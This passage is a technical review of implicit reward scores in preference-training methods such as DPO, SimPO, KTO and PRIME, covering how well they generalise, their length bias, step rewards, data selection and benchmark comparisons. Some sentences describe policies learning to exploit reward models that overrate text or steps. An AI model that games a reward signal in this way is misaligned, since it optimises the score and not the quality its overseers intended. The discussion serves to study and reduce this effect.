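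They then tested the idea on four small language models, using longer responses and training the whole network. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Preferred responses agreed ("A truthful reply is yes") and rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: no"). The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly, on both training and new prompts. On paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

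An accuracy that far below 50% means the implicit models had learned to score the wrong paraphrase higher almost every time. But the test used only two paraphrases on each side, so the exact figure probably depends heavily on those particular phrases.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds for each. They used 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs for training and 200 others for testing. They also had GPT-4.1 paraphrase both responses in each test pair, or translate them into French or Spanish, and they tested the models on new subjects with mathematics and code pairs. In a second run, they trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of mathematics solutions. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

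| Test pairs | Trained on UltraFeedback: explicit | Trained on UltraFeedback: implicit | Trained on RewardMATH: explicit | Trained on RewardMATH: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
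| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward model outperformed the implicit one in all 18 comparisons on the original test pairs and all 18 on the paraphrased ones. Both kinds of model had fitted the training pairs almost perfectly, so the difference is in how they generalised. The pattern was the same at other learning rates and values of $\beta$ on the one model tested with them.

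Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes of wording, but the UltraFeedback results support this less directly than the toy experiment does. With paraphrasing, the explicit models lost 6.5 points and the implicit ones 6.7. With translation into French, which replaces nearly every token, the explicit models lost 10.7 points and the implicit ones only 3.0. The implicit models already did worse on the original test pairs. The researchers suggest this is because those pairs also differ in wording from the training pairs. That is reasonable, but one would then expect translation to widen the gap, and it narrowed it. Perhaps the implicit models had also learned cues that survive translation, such as length or layout.

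The stronger evidence comes from the models trained on mathematics. Explicit and implicit models both reached 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which cover the same subject in different wording, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. Implicit models trained on general chat scored 73.7% on the same RewardBench pairs, so training on mathematics left implicit models less accurate on them than training on chat did. The explicit models' success may not entirely reflect sound mathematical judgement, since a model could get many of these pairs right by distinguishing human-written solutions from model-written ones.

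On new subjects, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better. On code, they scored 7.6 and 13.6 points higher after the two kinds of training. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to later work. This may be because the log-ratio compares RewardBench's nearly identical programs only from the bug onwards, while an explicit model has to detect the difference in a single vector summarising the whole program.

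A third kind of judge is given the question and the answer and asked whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability of the word "Yes". Trained on UltraFeedback, it reached 71.4% on the original pairs, 66.6% on the reworded and translated ones and 61.6% on new subjects, much like the explicit models. Like the implicit rewards, this score comes from token probabilities, but the token is a verdict on the response rather than part of it. A language model's probabilities can therefore make a robust score, and the weakness seems to come from scoring the response's own tokens.

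Another explanation was that an implicit reward model's task is harder because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is evidence against this. The log-ratio identified correct cycles almost perfectly, even though the policy produced none in one attempt at each of 1,000 training and 200 test graphs.

The theorem behind that experiment is less reassuring at practical settings. Under it, the probability of a correct answer can grow by a factor of up to $e^{\delta/\beta}$, where $\delta$ is the margin by which every correct response outscores every incorrect one. With $\delta=1$ and the experiment's $\beta$ of 0.01, the factor is $e^{100}$. A policy with that margin over every wrong answer would nearly always answer correctly, unless correct answers were extremely unlikely to begin with. The test pairs are a much weaker check, because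 each compares one cycle with one non-cycle. The score can pass that test while most of the probability goes to responses that appear in no pair.

### What carries over to IPO, KTO and SimPO

The reference model doesn't change during training, so its log-probability drops out of the gradient. A log-ratio and a plain log-probability therefore respond to an update in the same way, apart from scale. For the four objectives below, a small step changes the log-probability of an unseen response in proportion to

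$$a_w\,K(\bar y,y_w)-a_l\,K(\bar y,y_l)$$

and only the weights $a_w$ and $a_l$ depend on the objective:

| Objective | Weight on the preferred response | Weight on the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\sigma(-\beta h)$ | the same |
| IPO | $1/\tau-2h$ | the same |
| KTO | $\lambda_D\beta\,\sigma(u_w)\sigma(-u_w)$ | $\lambda_U\beta\,\sigma(u_l)\sigma(-u_l)$ |
| SimPO | $\frac{\beta}{n_w}\sigma(\gamma-g)$ | $\frac{\beta}{n_l}\sigma(\gamma-g)$ |

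Here $h$ is the gap between the log-ratios, $u$ is $\beta(s-z_0)$, $g$ is the gap between SimPO's scores and $n$ is a response's length. The coefficients $\rho_{ij}$ are inside $K$, so all four objectives tend to lower the probability of a near-synonym of the token they raise, though by varying amounts. IPO's weight turns negative once a pair exceeds its target margin, which also reverses the side effects on other responses.

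The 50% theorem holds for IPO, whose two weights are equal, but not in general for SimPO or KTO. With SimPO, training also leaves the gap between two unseen tokens unchanged, so the SFT model's likelihood determines the accuracy on such tokens, which may be above or below 50%. KTO usually gives the two responses different weights, so the gap between unseen tokens changes. The change depends on the probability the model already assigned to each token, which need not reflect quality.

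The experiments tested the DPO-style score, with one exception. Razin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with the plain log-probability as the reward. The pattern was the same, so the reference model is not the cause. The resulting model did worse than the explicit model on reworded responses and as well or better on new subjects. Its score was the sum over tokens, so this variant resembles CPO without its SFT term. The result is weaker evidence about SimPO, which averages over tokens and adds a target margin, and it doesn't show how IPO's or KTO's weights would change the size of the effect.

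### Why log-ratios grow with length

$K$ has a term for every pair of token positions. Other things being equal, an unseen response of 300 tokens has three times as many terms as one of 100, and a long training response has more influence than a short one. Meng and colleagues similarly argue that longer responses receive larger gradient updates in DPO and can dominate training, whereas SimPO divides each response's gradient by its length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length and a modified loss that shortened the trained models' answers by 10% to 40%.

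In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured how far length accounts for DPO's score. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries. Preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones in both datasets (80 against 76 tokens on average in the dialogues), yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. The score had little or no correlation with length on the datasets' responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained models' own answers.

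Park and colleagues attribute this to the score going wrong on text unlike the training data, much as explicit reward models do in RLHF. Part of the effect may simply come from summing over more tokens. The average log-ratio of the policy's own text is a KL divergence, as with KTO's reference point. This also holds for each token, so every token the policy writes adds a positive amount on average. If that amount is 0.05, a 100-token answer has a log-ratio of about 5 and a 300-token answer about 15, whatever their quality. Responses from a dataset come from other writers, so the average log-ratio of their tokens can be positive or negative, and the sum need not grow with length.

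This matters for reasoning problems, where incorrect solutions are usually longer than correct ones. For this reason, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, reject the log-ratio for ranking solutions. They instead train the model so that the probability of one reserved token after the solution ends serves as the score. Like the "Yes" judge's score, this one isn't a sum over the response's own tokens, so extra tokens don't inflate it directly.

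### What SimPO's length correlations measure

Meng and colleagues computed the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability on held-out data. It was 0.82 for a model trained with SimPO without the division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. They take this as evidence that the division prevents the model from exploiting length, and that DPO's reference model partly has the same effect.

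SimPO's trained score is the average log-probability (up to $\beta$), so 0.34 describes how its reward varies with length. DPO's score is the log-ratio, and the model without length normalisation was trained on the summed log-probability, so neither 0.82 nor 0.59 is the correlation of that model's reward with length. Some positive correlation is expected even before preference training, since later tokens in a long answer have more context to make them predictable. The SFT model's correlation was similar to SimPO's.

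The correlations also don't predict how long a model's answers are, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. Their Mistral Base model trained with SimPO had the lowest correlation of the three, but its answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 26% longer than the DPO model's and about twice as long as the SFT model's.

In UltraFeedback training pairs where the preferred response was shorter, the model trained without SimPO's division by length tended to score the rejected response higher. With the division, the preferred response scored higher on average at every difference in length. Because these were training pairs, the result shows what each loss can fit but not how the models would score new responses.

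### Correcting a score for length

Park and colleagues remove length by adding a penalty of $\alpha$ per token to the RLHF objective. Repeating DPO's derivation with this penalty gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)+\alpha n$$

and the loss, called R-DPO, is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta h+\alpha(n_w-n_l)\big)$$

Suppose $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha=0.01$, and 80% of people prefer the first of two responses, which is 100 tokens longer than the second. The argument of $\sigma$ should be 1.39, the log-odds of the preference. The length term contributes 1, so the log-ratio term only has to contribute 0.39. If the first response were 100 tokens shorter than the second, the log-ratio term would have to contribute 2.39.

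An R-DPO model has two possible scores. The scaled log-ratio plus $\alpha n$ estimates what the raters prefer, including any taste for long answers. The scaled log-ratio alone estimates that preference minus the length penalty. The two scores can rank a pair of answers differently, and the second may agree less often with held-out human labels because the penalty has worked as intended.

Other developers average the log-ratio over tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, trains with this version of DPO because a summed gap partly reflects length. It sets $\beta=5$, which for a 200-token response is equivalent to $\beta=0.025$ on the summed log-ratio. Averaging stops the score from growing with length but loses DPO's link to RLHF, and it doesn't always help. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) used DPO's score gaps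 to choose training pairs for a reward model, and dividing by length did not improve the data selected.

Length is also only one feature of style. On *RMGAP*, whose responses vary in several aspects of style, the log-ratio of the DPO-trained Tulu 3 8B did only slightly better than chance in all four subject areas, including chat and safety.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one such feature can strengthen another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. The answers became shorter as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and were less often correct on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

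Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of responses, including ranking accuracy, can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere. To detect the difference, researchers need to test responses from the policy trained on the corrected reward and check features other than the one removed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift.

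## The scores at work: choosing answers, grading steps and selecting data

Researchers also use implicit rewards for tasks that preference losses don't directly train for, such as picking one of 64 solutions to a problem, grading an unfinished solution, or choosing preference pairs to train on. A score that only fits its training pairs should do badly at these tasks. Most of the evidence is about log-ratio rewards and mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer.

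### A reward for every step

An outcome reward model scores a complete solution, while a process reward model scores each step. Training a process reward model normally requires a label for every step. One common method, Math-Shepherd, has a model finish each partial solution several times and labels its last step by whether, or how often, those completions reach the right answer. A ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires 80 extra completions.

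Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, show that a log-ratio trained only on complete solutions provides step rewards at no extra cost. The score of a solution up to step $t$ is

$$q_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_{\le t}\mid x)}$$

and the reward for the step is $q_t-q_{t-1}$, which is $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios of the step's own tokens. They prove that

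$$q_t=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

where $r$ is the implicit reward of the complete solution. The score of an unfinished solution is thus a kind of average over all the ways the reference model might finish it. To see why, note that $e^{r/\beta}$ is the probability ratio of the whole solution. Averaging it over the reference model's continuations replaces their reference probabilities with the policy's, which sum to one, so only the ratio for the part already written remains.

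For example, let $\beta=1$ and suppose the reference model starts half its solutions with opening A and half with opening B. It finishes correctly 90% of the time after A and 10% after B. If training multiplies the probability of every correct solution by 1.8 and of every wrong one by 0.2, opening A scores log 1.64, or 0.49, and opening B scores log 0.36, or −1.02. The step scores then reflect the chance of success, although nobody labelled the steps.

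But the proof uses only the fact that probabilities sum to one, so it holds for any two language models, trained or not. For example, a policy could choose between the openings as before but then always finish correctly. Correct solutions would score 0.11 after opening A and 2.30 after opening B, and wrong ones would score minus infinity. Every correct solution would rank above every wrong one, yet both openings would score exactly zero. A score can therefore rank complete answers perfectly while its step scores contain no information, and only experiments can show whether training produces informative step scores.

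### Four losses on the same problems

Yuan, Li and colleagues took about 33,000 mathematics problems, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight solutions to each, and checked the final answers. They then trained the same model as a scorer with each of four losses, using $\beta=0.05$. DPO and NCA, the noise-contrastive loss, use pairs of one correct and one wrong solution, while KTO and cross-entropy use single solutions. The cross-entropy loss is the BCO loss without the shift.

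Their test was best-of-N sampling on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A model writes N solutions, the scorer grades every step, and the solution with the highest minimum step reward becomes the final answer. Three models wrote solutions with N at 4, 16 and 64, so each scorer has nine accuracies. The last column of the table shows how many problems the scorer solved when it wrote the answers itself.

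| Scorer | Mistral-7B, N = 64 | Llama-3.1-8B, N = 64 | Llama-3.1-70B, N = 64 | Mean of all nine | Scorer's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| NCA | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| Untrained model's likelihood | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| No scorer (one attempt) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 | |

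DPO and NCA did better than the best public process reward models in the comparison, which averaged 49.1%. They also beat a Math-Shepherd model trained on the same problems, which scored 47.8%. Producing that model's labels and training it took about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy scorer. KTO did not outperform strong baselines, although Yuan, Li and colleagues say all four losses did. Its log-ratio chose answers no better than the plain likelihood of the model it started from.

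KTO and cross-entropy used the same data and the same log-ratio, so the difference in their results must come from the loss. KTO nearly ignores examples that the model scores badly wrong, while cross-entropy does not. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected this to hurt when labels are clean, and labels from checked mathematics answers are about as clean as any. This explanation fits the result, but nobody tested it here.

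With 500 problems, each accuracy has a margin of error of about four points, so the one-point difference between DPO and NCA could easily be due to chance. Some of DPO's lead over cross-entropy may also come from how the data were balanced. When Yuan, Li and colleagues trained with cross-entropy on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions for each problem, its average rose to 49.0%. Balancing only the dataset as a whole, by discarding examples at random, lowered it to 47.8%.

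Cross-entropy did better than DPO when data were scarce. It improved the answers of all three models even when trained on a single solution per problem. DPO was undertrained with two solutions per problem. It needs one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem, and at most half of the problems can be expected to supply such a pair. For both losses, adding solutions per problem helped more than adding problems.

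Yuan, Li and colleagues also continued training the DPO scorer on step labels from their Math-Shepherd model, but the average of the nine accuracies stayed at about 50%. They caution that the labels were noisy and that another training method might make better use of them.

DPO produced the best scorer but the worst problem solver, cutting the model's own accuracy from 45.2% to 25.8%. KTO produced the worst scorer but was the only loss that raised this accuracy. A developer who wants both good scoring and good problem solving may therefore need two models.

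### What one pair at a time cannot test

Best-of-N depends on the top of the ranking, so two scorers with the same pairwise accuracy can choose different answers. Suppose a problem has ten correct and ten wrong solutions, which makes 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong. A scorer whose only mistake is to rank one wrong solution above everything else gets 90 pairs right but picks a wrong answer. A scorer whose only mistake is to rank one correct solution below everything else also gets 90 pairs right, but it picks a correct answer. Adding candidates creates more chances for a wrong one to receive an extreme score.

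This may have happened to two of the four scorers. As N rose from 4 to 64, accuracy on the 70-billion-parameter model's solutions fell from 72.6% to 67.2% with KTO and from 70.6% to 67.2% with cross-entropy. With DPO it stayed at about 72%.

Voting protects against a single overrated solution. One can add up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and choose the answer with the highest total. KTO and cross-entropy gained most from this. Both did worse than a simple majority vote when used alone, but cross-entropy was the best of the four when combined with voting. However, the totals depend on the overall level of the scores, which ranking accuracy does not measure. If three solutions with one answer score −1 each and a single solution with another answer scores −2, the totals are −3 and −2, and the less popular answer wins. Adding 3 to every score changes the totals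 to 6 and 1, and the more popular answer wins.

Outside mathematics, the log-ratio has done worse at choosing among several answers. On *RMGAP*, the DPO-trained Tulu 3 8B picked the right response in 31.1% of best-of-N tests, compared with 49.2% for the explicit reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. That gap of 18 points is slightly larger than the 15-point gap in their pairwise accuracies.

Best-of-N also gives only indirect evidence about step grades, since a scorer can reject a wrong solution without locating the error. *ProcessBench* (2024) raises this objection and adds that best-of-N results depend heavily on which model wrote the solutions. Its own test is to find the earliest wrong step. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) applies explicit reward models trained on outcomes to that test, grading each step by the change in score from the end of the previous step to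 the end of the current one. A threshold tuned on one part of the benchmark then separates correct steps from wrong ones. A single threshold works only if a drop of a given size means the same thing in every problem, which neither pairwise accuracy nor best-of-N requires.

### Grading steps without the reference

Removing the reference model made DPO-trained models much worse at judging safety and the harder chat pairs on RewardBench, but it made almost no difference in best-of-N mathematics. Yuan, Li and colleagues trained a scorer with the DPO loss but without a reference, so its score was the summed log-probability. This loss is CPO's without the SFT term. The scorer averaged 50.3%, against 50.4% for DPO with a reference in both training and scoring.

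Their explanation is that the starting model, which had already been through preference training, could tell good steps from bad ones. A good step is then likely under both models, so subtracting the reference's log-probability lowers its reward. The starting model's results before DPO training support this. Choosing by its likelihood alone raised the average from 39.1% to 45.8%, more than half of the improvement DPO training eventually brought.

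At N = 64, the reference-free scorer did 1.2 and 1.8 points better than DPO on solutions written by the two Llama models and 3.2 points worse on Mistral's. The scorer was a Llama model, so its likelihood may partly reflect how closely a solution resembles its own output. Using a reference model would subtract that effect. The differences are within the margin of error, but they suggest keeping the reference when the solutions come from an unrelated model. Keeping it makes generating and scoring together take about 50% longer than with an ordinary process reward model when Mistral-7B writes the solutions, but only 10% longer when the 70-billion-parameter Llama does.

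With a uniform reference, the formula for $q_t$ still holds, but it averages over random strings of tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, so $q_t$ no longer estimates the chance of finishing correctly. SimPO's score fits even less well because it divides by the length of the complete response. That length is unknown while the model is still writing, so a step's contribution to the final score is not fixed when the step ends. One could average over each step's own tokens instead, but these averages do not add up to the score that SimPO trained.

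### Keeping the score current during reinforcement learning

A policy trained against a fixed reward model gradually learns to write text that the reward model overrates. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIME, which avoids this by training the scorer alongside the policy. Both start as copies of the same SFT model. At each step, the policy writes four solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. The scorer learns from the results with the cross-entropy loss, and the policy learns from the results plus the scorer's reward for each token. Because the scorer is a separate model, it doesn't matter if this training makes it worse at solving problems.

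Updating the scorer with the DPO loss worked about as well as using cross-entropy. After 96 steps, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 32.4% with the DPO loss and 32.3% with cross-entropy. Cui and colleagues chose cross-entropy because it needs less memory. They note that the log-ratio can match the outcome labels only up to a constant for each prompt, and that this constant cancels, as in DPO, because PRIME compares solutions to the same problem.

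Continuing to update the scorer mattered more than training it in advance. A scorer trained in advance on 500,000 extra examples and then frozen was highly accurate at first but became less accurate as the policy changed, while scorers that kept learning became more accurate. The one that started from the plain SFT model, with all its rewards initially zero, led to a better policy than the one trained in advance.

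Cui and colleagues ran several reinforcement learning algorithms for 240 steps, with and without the token rewards. The table gives the average accuracy on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks.

| Algorithm | Final-answer check only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

The gains are consistent, though some of the benchmarks are small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. With RLOO, PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps. Each step took 28% longer, so the total time was about half. The paper's larger figure, a gain of 16.7 points over the SFT model, includes all the gains from reinforcement learning.

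A more accurate scorer did not always help. Updating the scorer before computing the rewards, rather than after, raised its accuracy on the policy's solutions but left the policy's training reward about the same. The scorer's size also made little difference. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, scorers of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave averages of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%.

Cui and colleagues also interpret the token rewards as potential-based shaping, a way of adding intermediate rewards that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. This guarantee requires the added rewards to sum to the same total for every solution. PRIME's rewards sum to the log-ratio of the whole solution, which varies between solutions, so a scorer that overrates some wrong solutions can make the policy more likely to produce them. The answer check and the continual updates only reduce this risk.

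Adding up step rewards carries a related risk. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, a method based on the premise that an imperfect scorer's errors accumulate in the sum and that the policy learns to exploit overrated steps. PURE instead uses the lowest step reward, much as Yuan, Li and colleagues do when choosing among finished solutions.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to agents, with one reward for each action. It returns to a DPO-style loss and uses the policy from the previous update as the reference. The paper points out that PRIME works only for tasks whose outcome is either success or failure. A pairwise loss requires only a ranking of two attempts.

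### Choosing training data by the gap

The gap between two scores can also help select preference pairs for training. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* keeps the pairs with the smallest gaps, on the theory that a model learns most from close cases. A trained DPO model and its SFT version score every pair in a dataset, and a different model trains on the 10% with the smallest gaps. This saves training time, but the two scoring models must still process every response.

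On four datasets, DPO training on the selected tenth gave length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 17.9% to 20.6%, against 17.8% to 18.7% for the full data. The selected tenth beat a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points on every dataset. On Skywork, even the random tenth did better than the full data (19.6% against 18.1%), so part of the benefit there came from using fewer pairs. For three of the four datasets, explicit reward models trained on the selected pairs had a lower total score on RewardBench than those trained on all the pairs. Their accuracy on Reasoning was lower for all four datasets, and for Skywork it fell from 83.5% to 61.4%.

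The method ranks pairs by the signed gap, which fits poorly with its rationale. The paper argues that pairs with a gap near zero have the largest gradients, but it leaves aside pairs with negative gaps, where the scoring model prefers the rejected response. These pairs come first in the ranking. If they make up more than 10% of the data, the selected tenth contains only these pairs and no close cases in the intended sense. The selection will include both hard and mislabelled pairs.

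Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, try to filter out such pairs. They rank each pair by the absolute gap in an explicit reward model's scores minus the absolute gap in implicit rewards. In one of their examples, the reward model scores a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model's implicit reward is 5.5 higher for the correct one. Subtracting the signed gaps would give the pair a very high value of 11.7. Subtracting the absolute gaps gives 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3, so the pair is unlikely to be selected.

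For the implicit gap they use SimPO's score, because every log-ratio is zero before training. Training on the best 40% of pairs by their measure, instead of a random 40%, raised length-controlled win rates by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 6.2 points for Gemma-2-9B. Selecting by small implicit gaps alone also helped, but less. Because the scores come from chat models not yet trained with SimPO, the result supports average log-probability as a rough measure of what a model already prefers, but it is not evidence about what models learn from SimPO's loss.

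Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2024), in *SeRA*, do the opposite and keep the pairs with the largest gaps. After a first round of training, the model scores its own training data, keeps the top 70% and adds pairs of its own responses, also chosen for large gaps. Compared with ordinary repeated training, SeRA raised TinyLlama's win rate against its SFT version from 64.5% to 74.2% with DPO and from 56.5% to 69.3% with IPO, but only from 70.6% to 70.8% with SLiC. It lowered Mistral-7B's win rate with DPO from 89.0% to 86.9%. Selecting pairs without adding the model's responses brought smaller gains, from 63.0% to 65.4% on Anthropic's dialogues and from 59.6% to 61.0% on Reddit summaries. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) also trains a model repeatedly on its own implicit rewards.

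Both rules can work because a small gap means different things in the two methods, so the size of a gap does not by itself measure data quality. In SeRA, the model has already trained on the pair, so a small gap means it failed to fit the label, which may be wrong. Ko and colleagues found that SeRA's advantage grew when they deliberately swapped 20% or 40% of the labels. In the difficulty-based method, a separate model provides the gap, so a small one may mean only that the comparison is close.

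Developers can also use the gap during training. *β-DPO* (2024) adjusts $\beta$ for each batch according to the gaps. This raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 40.4% to 43.4% with DPO's score and from 44.4% to 46.0% with SimPO's.

These methods use the size of the gap between scores, so SimPO's and ORPO's scores could select different data even though they rank any one model's responses in the same order.

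## What comparisons of the trained models show about the choice of score

For someone who only wants a model that writes well and won't use its score after training, the choice of score matters only if it leads to a better policy. Two large comparisons gave conflicting results. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO clearly outperformed eight other objectives, including DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight objectives under one protocol and found that log-ratios and reference-free scores produced about equally good models.

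### SimPO against eight alternatives

Meng and colleagues tested all nine objectives in four set-ups. Each set-up used Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B and started training from either an SFT model they had trained themselves (Base) or the developer's chat model (Instruct). The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Objective | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama-3 Base | Llama-3 Instruct |
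|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |

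SimPO led the best alternative by 3.6 to 4.8 points and DPO by 3.8 to 6.4. It also came first in three of the four set-ups on Arena-Hard. This benchmark has 500 technical queries, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4. In the fourth set-up, Mistral Instruct, CPO had a win rate of 22.6% and SimPO 21.0%. CPO's answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's on average, and Arena-Hard does not correct for length.

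Dropping the reference model can't explain SimPO's success, because DPO beat the four other reference-free objectives in every set-up. The average log-probability alone can't explain it either, because RRHF and ORPO rank any given model's responses exactly as SimPO does, yet their policies trailed SimPO's by 7 to 16 points. The three objectives differ in the curve they apply to the gap, the target margin and whether they include an SFT term.

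In the Mistral ablations, SimPO fell below DPO in both set-ups without the division by length. With the division but no margin, it led DPO by 1.7 points in Base and 4.1 in Instruct. Most of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO in Base therefore came from the margin, which does not change how the score ranks responses.

AlpacaEval 2 also measures only one kind of quality. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the Llama-3 Base model scored 46.3% before preference training, 31.5% after SimPO, 38.7% after DPO and 50.0% after ORPO. Meng and colleagues think ORPO avoided a drop because of its SFT term. If so, its advantage on GSM8K comes from that term and not from its log-odds score.

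### One protocol for eight objectives

Gorbatovski and colleagues tried to remove the differences in training recipe that usually accompany a new objective. In their main experiments, every model is first trained with SFT on UltraChat and then for one pass on UltraFeedback pairs. Every objective has a coefficient $\beta$, which multiplies the score in most of them and sets the targets in IPO and Cal-DPO. The researchers tested at least six values of $\beta$, usually combined with three or four learning rates. The study took about 651 GPU-days.

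ORPO and ASFT, which are one-stage objectives without a $\beta$, needed changes to fit. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the SFT into a stage of its own and kept only the preference term. They tested this change on Llama 3.1 8B using UltraFeedback for both stages, so the separate stage brought in no new data:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| ORPO in one stage, from the pretrained model | 14.8 |
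| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 |

Adding an SFT stage did not help while the SFT term stayed in the loss, but removing the term from the second stage raised the win rate by almost 11 points. The SFT term may have kept much of the training on imitation. For the earlier pair of 50 and 20 tokens, it pushes each preferred token about 1.3 times as hard as the odds term does, even with $\lambda=1$, the best value found for the one-stage version. ASFT gained less, going from 14.5% in one stage to 16.4% in two.

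Tuning $\beta$ instead of keeping its original value of 1 added a further 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT in the main Llama 3.1 8B experiment. With a 3-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, it added 7 points for ORPO and 43 for ASFT. Since $\beta$ doesn't affect how a score ranks responses, all these gains came from the way the loss trained the policy.

### Pairwise losses, pointwise losses and the score

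When each objective is at its best setting, the results differ by type of loss. The table gives length-controlled win rates for two Llama models trained on UltraFeedback, and the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B on six mathematics benchmarks after training on mathematics pairs.

| Objective | Score | Loss | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log-ratio | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
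| IPO | log-ratio | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | average log-probability | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | log-odds of $P$ | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| APO-zero | log-ratio | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| NCA | log-ratio | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | log-ratio | mostly pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | log-odds of $P$ | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

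On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, every pairwise objective beat every pointwise one, and the group averages differed by 5.1 points. The pairwise objectives also beat the pointwise ones on Mistral 7B in both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, though some margins were smaller. On AlpacaEval 2, for example, SimPO's length-controlled win rate with Mistral was 23.1%, against 22.5% for Cal-DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged each objective's three best settings on Llama 8B to check that no ranking depended on one lucky run, and the two groups still did not overlap.

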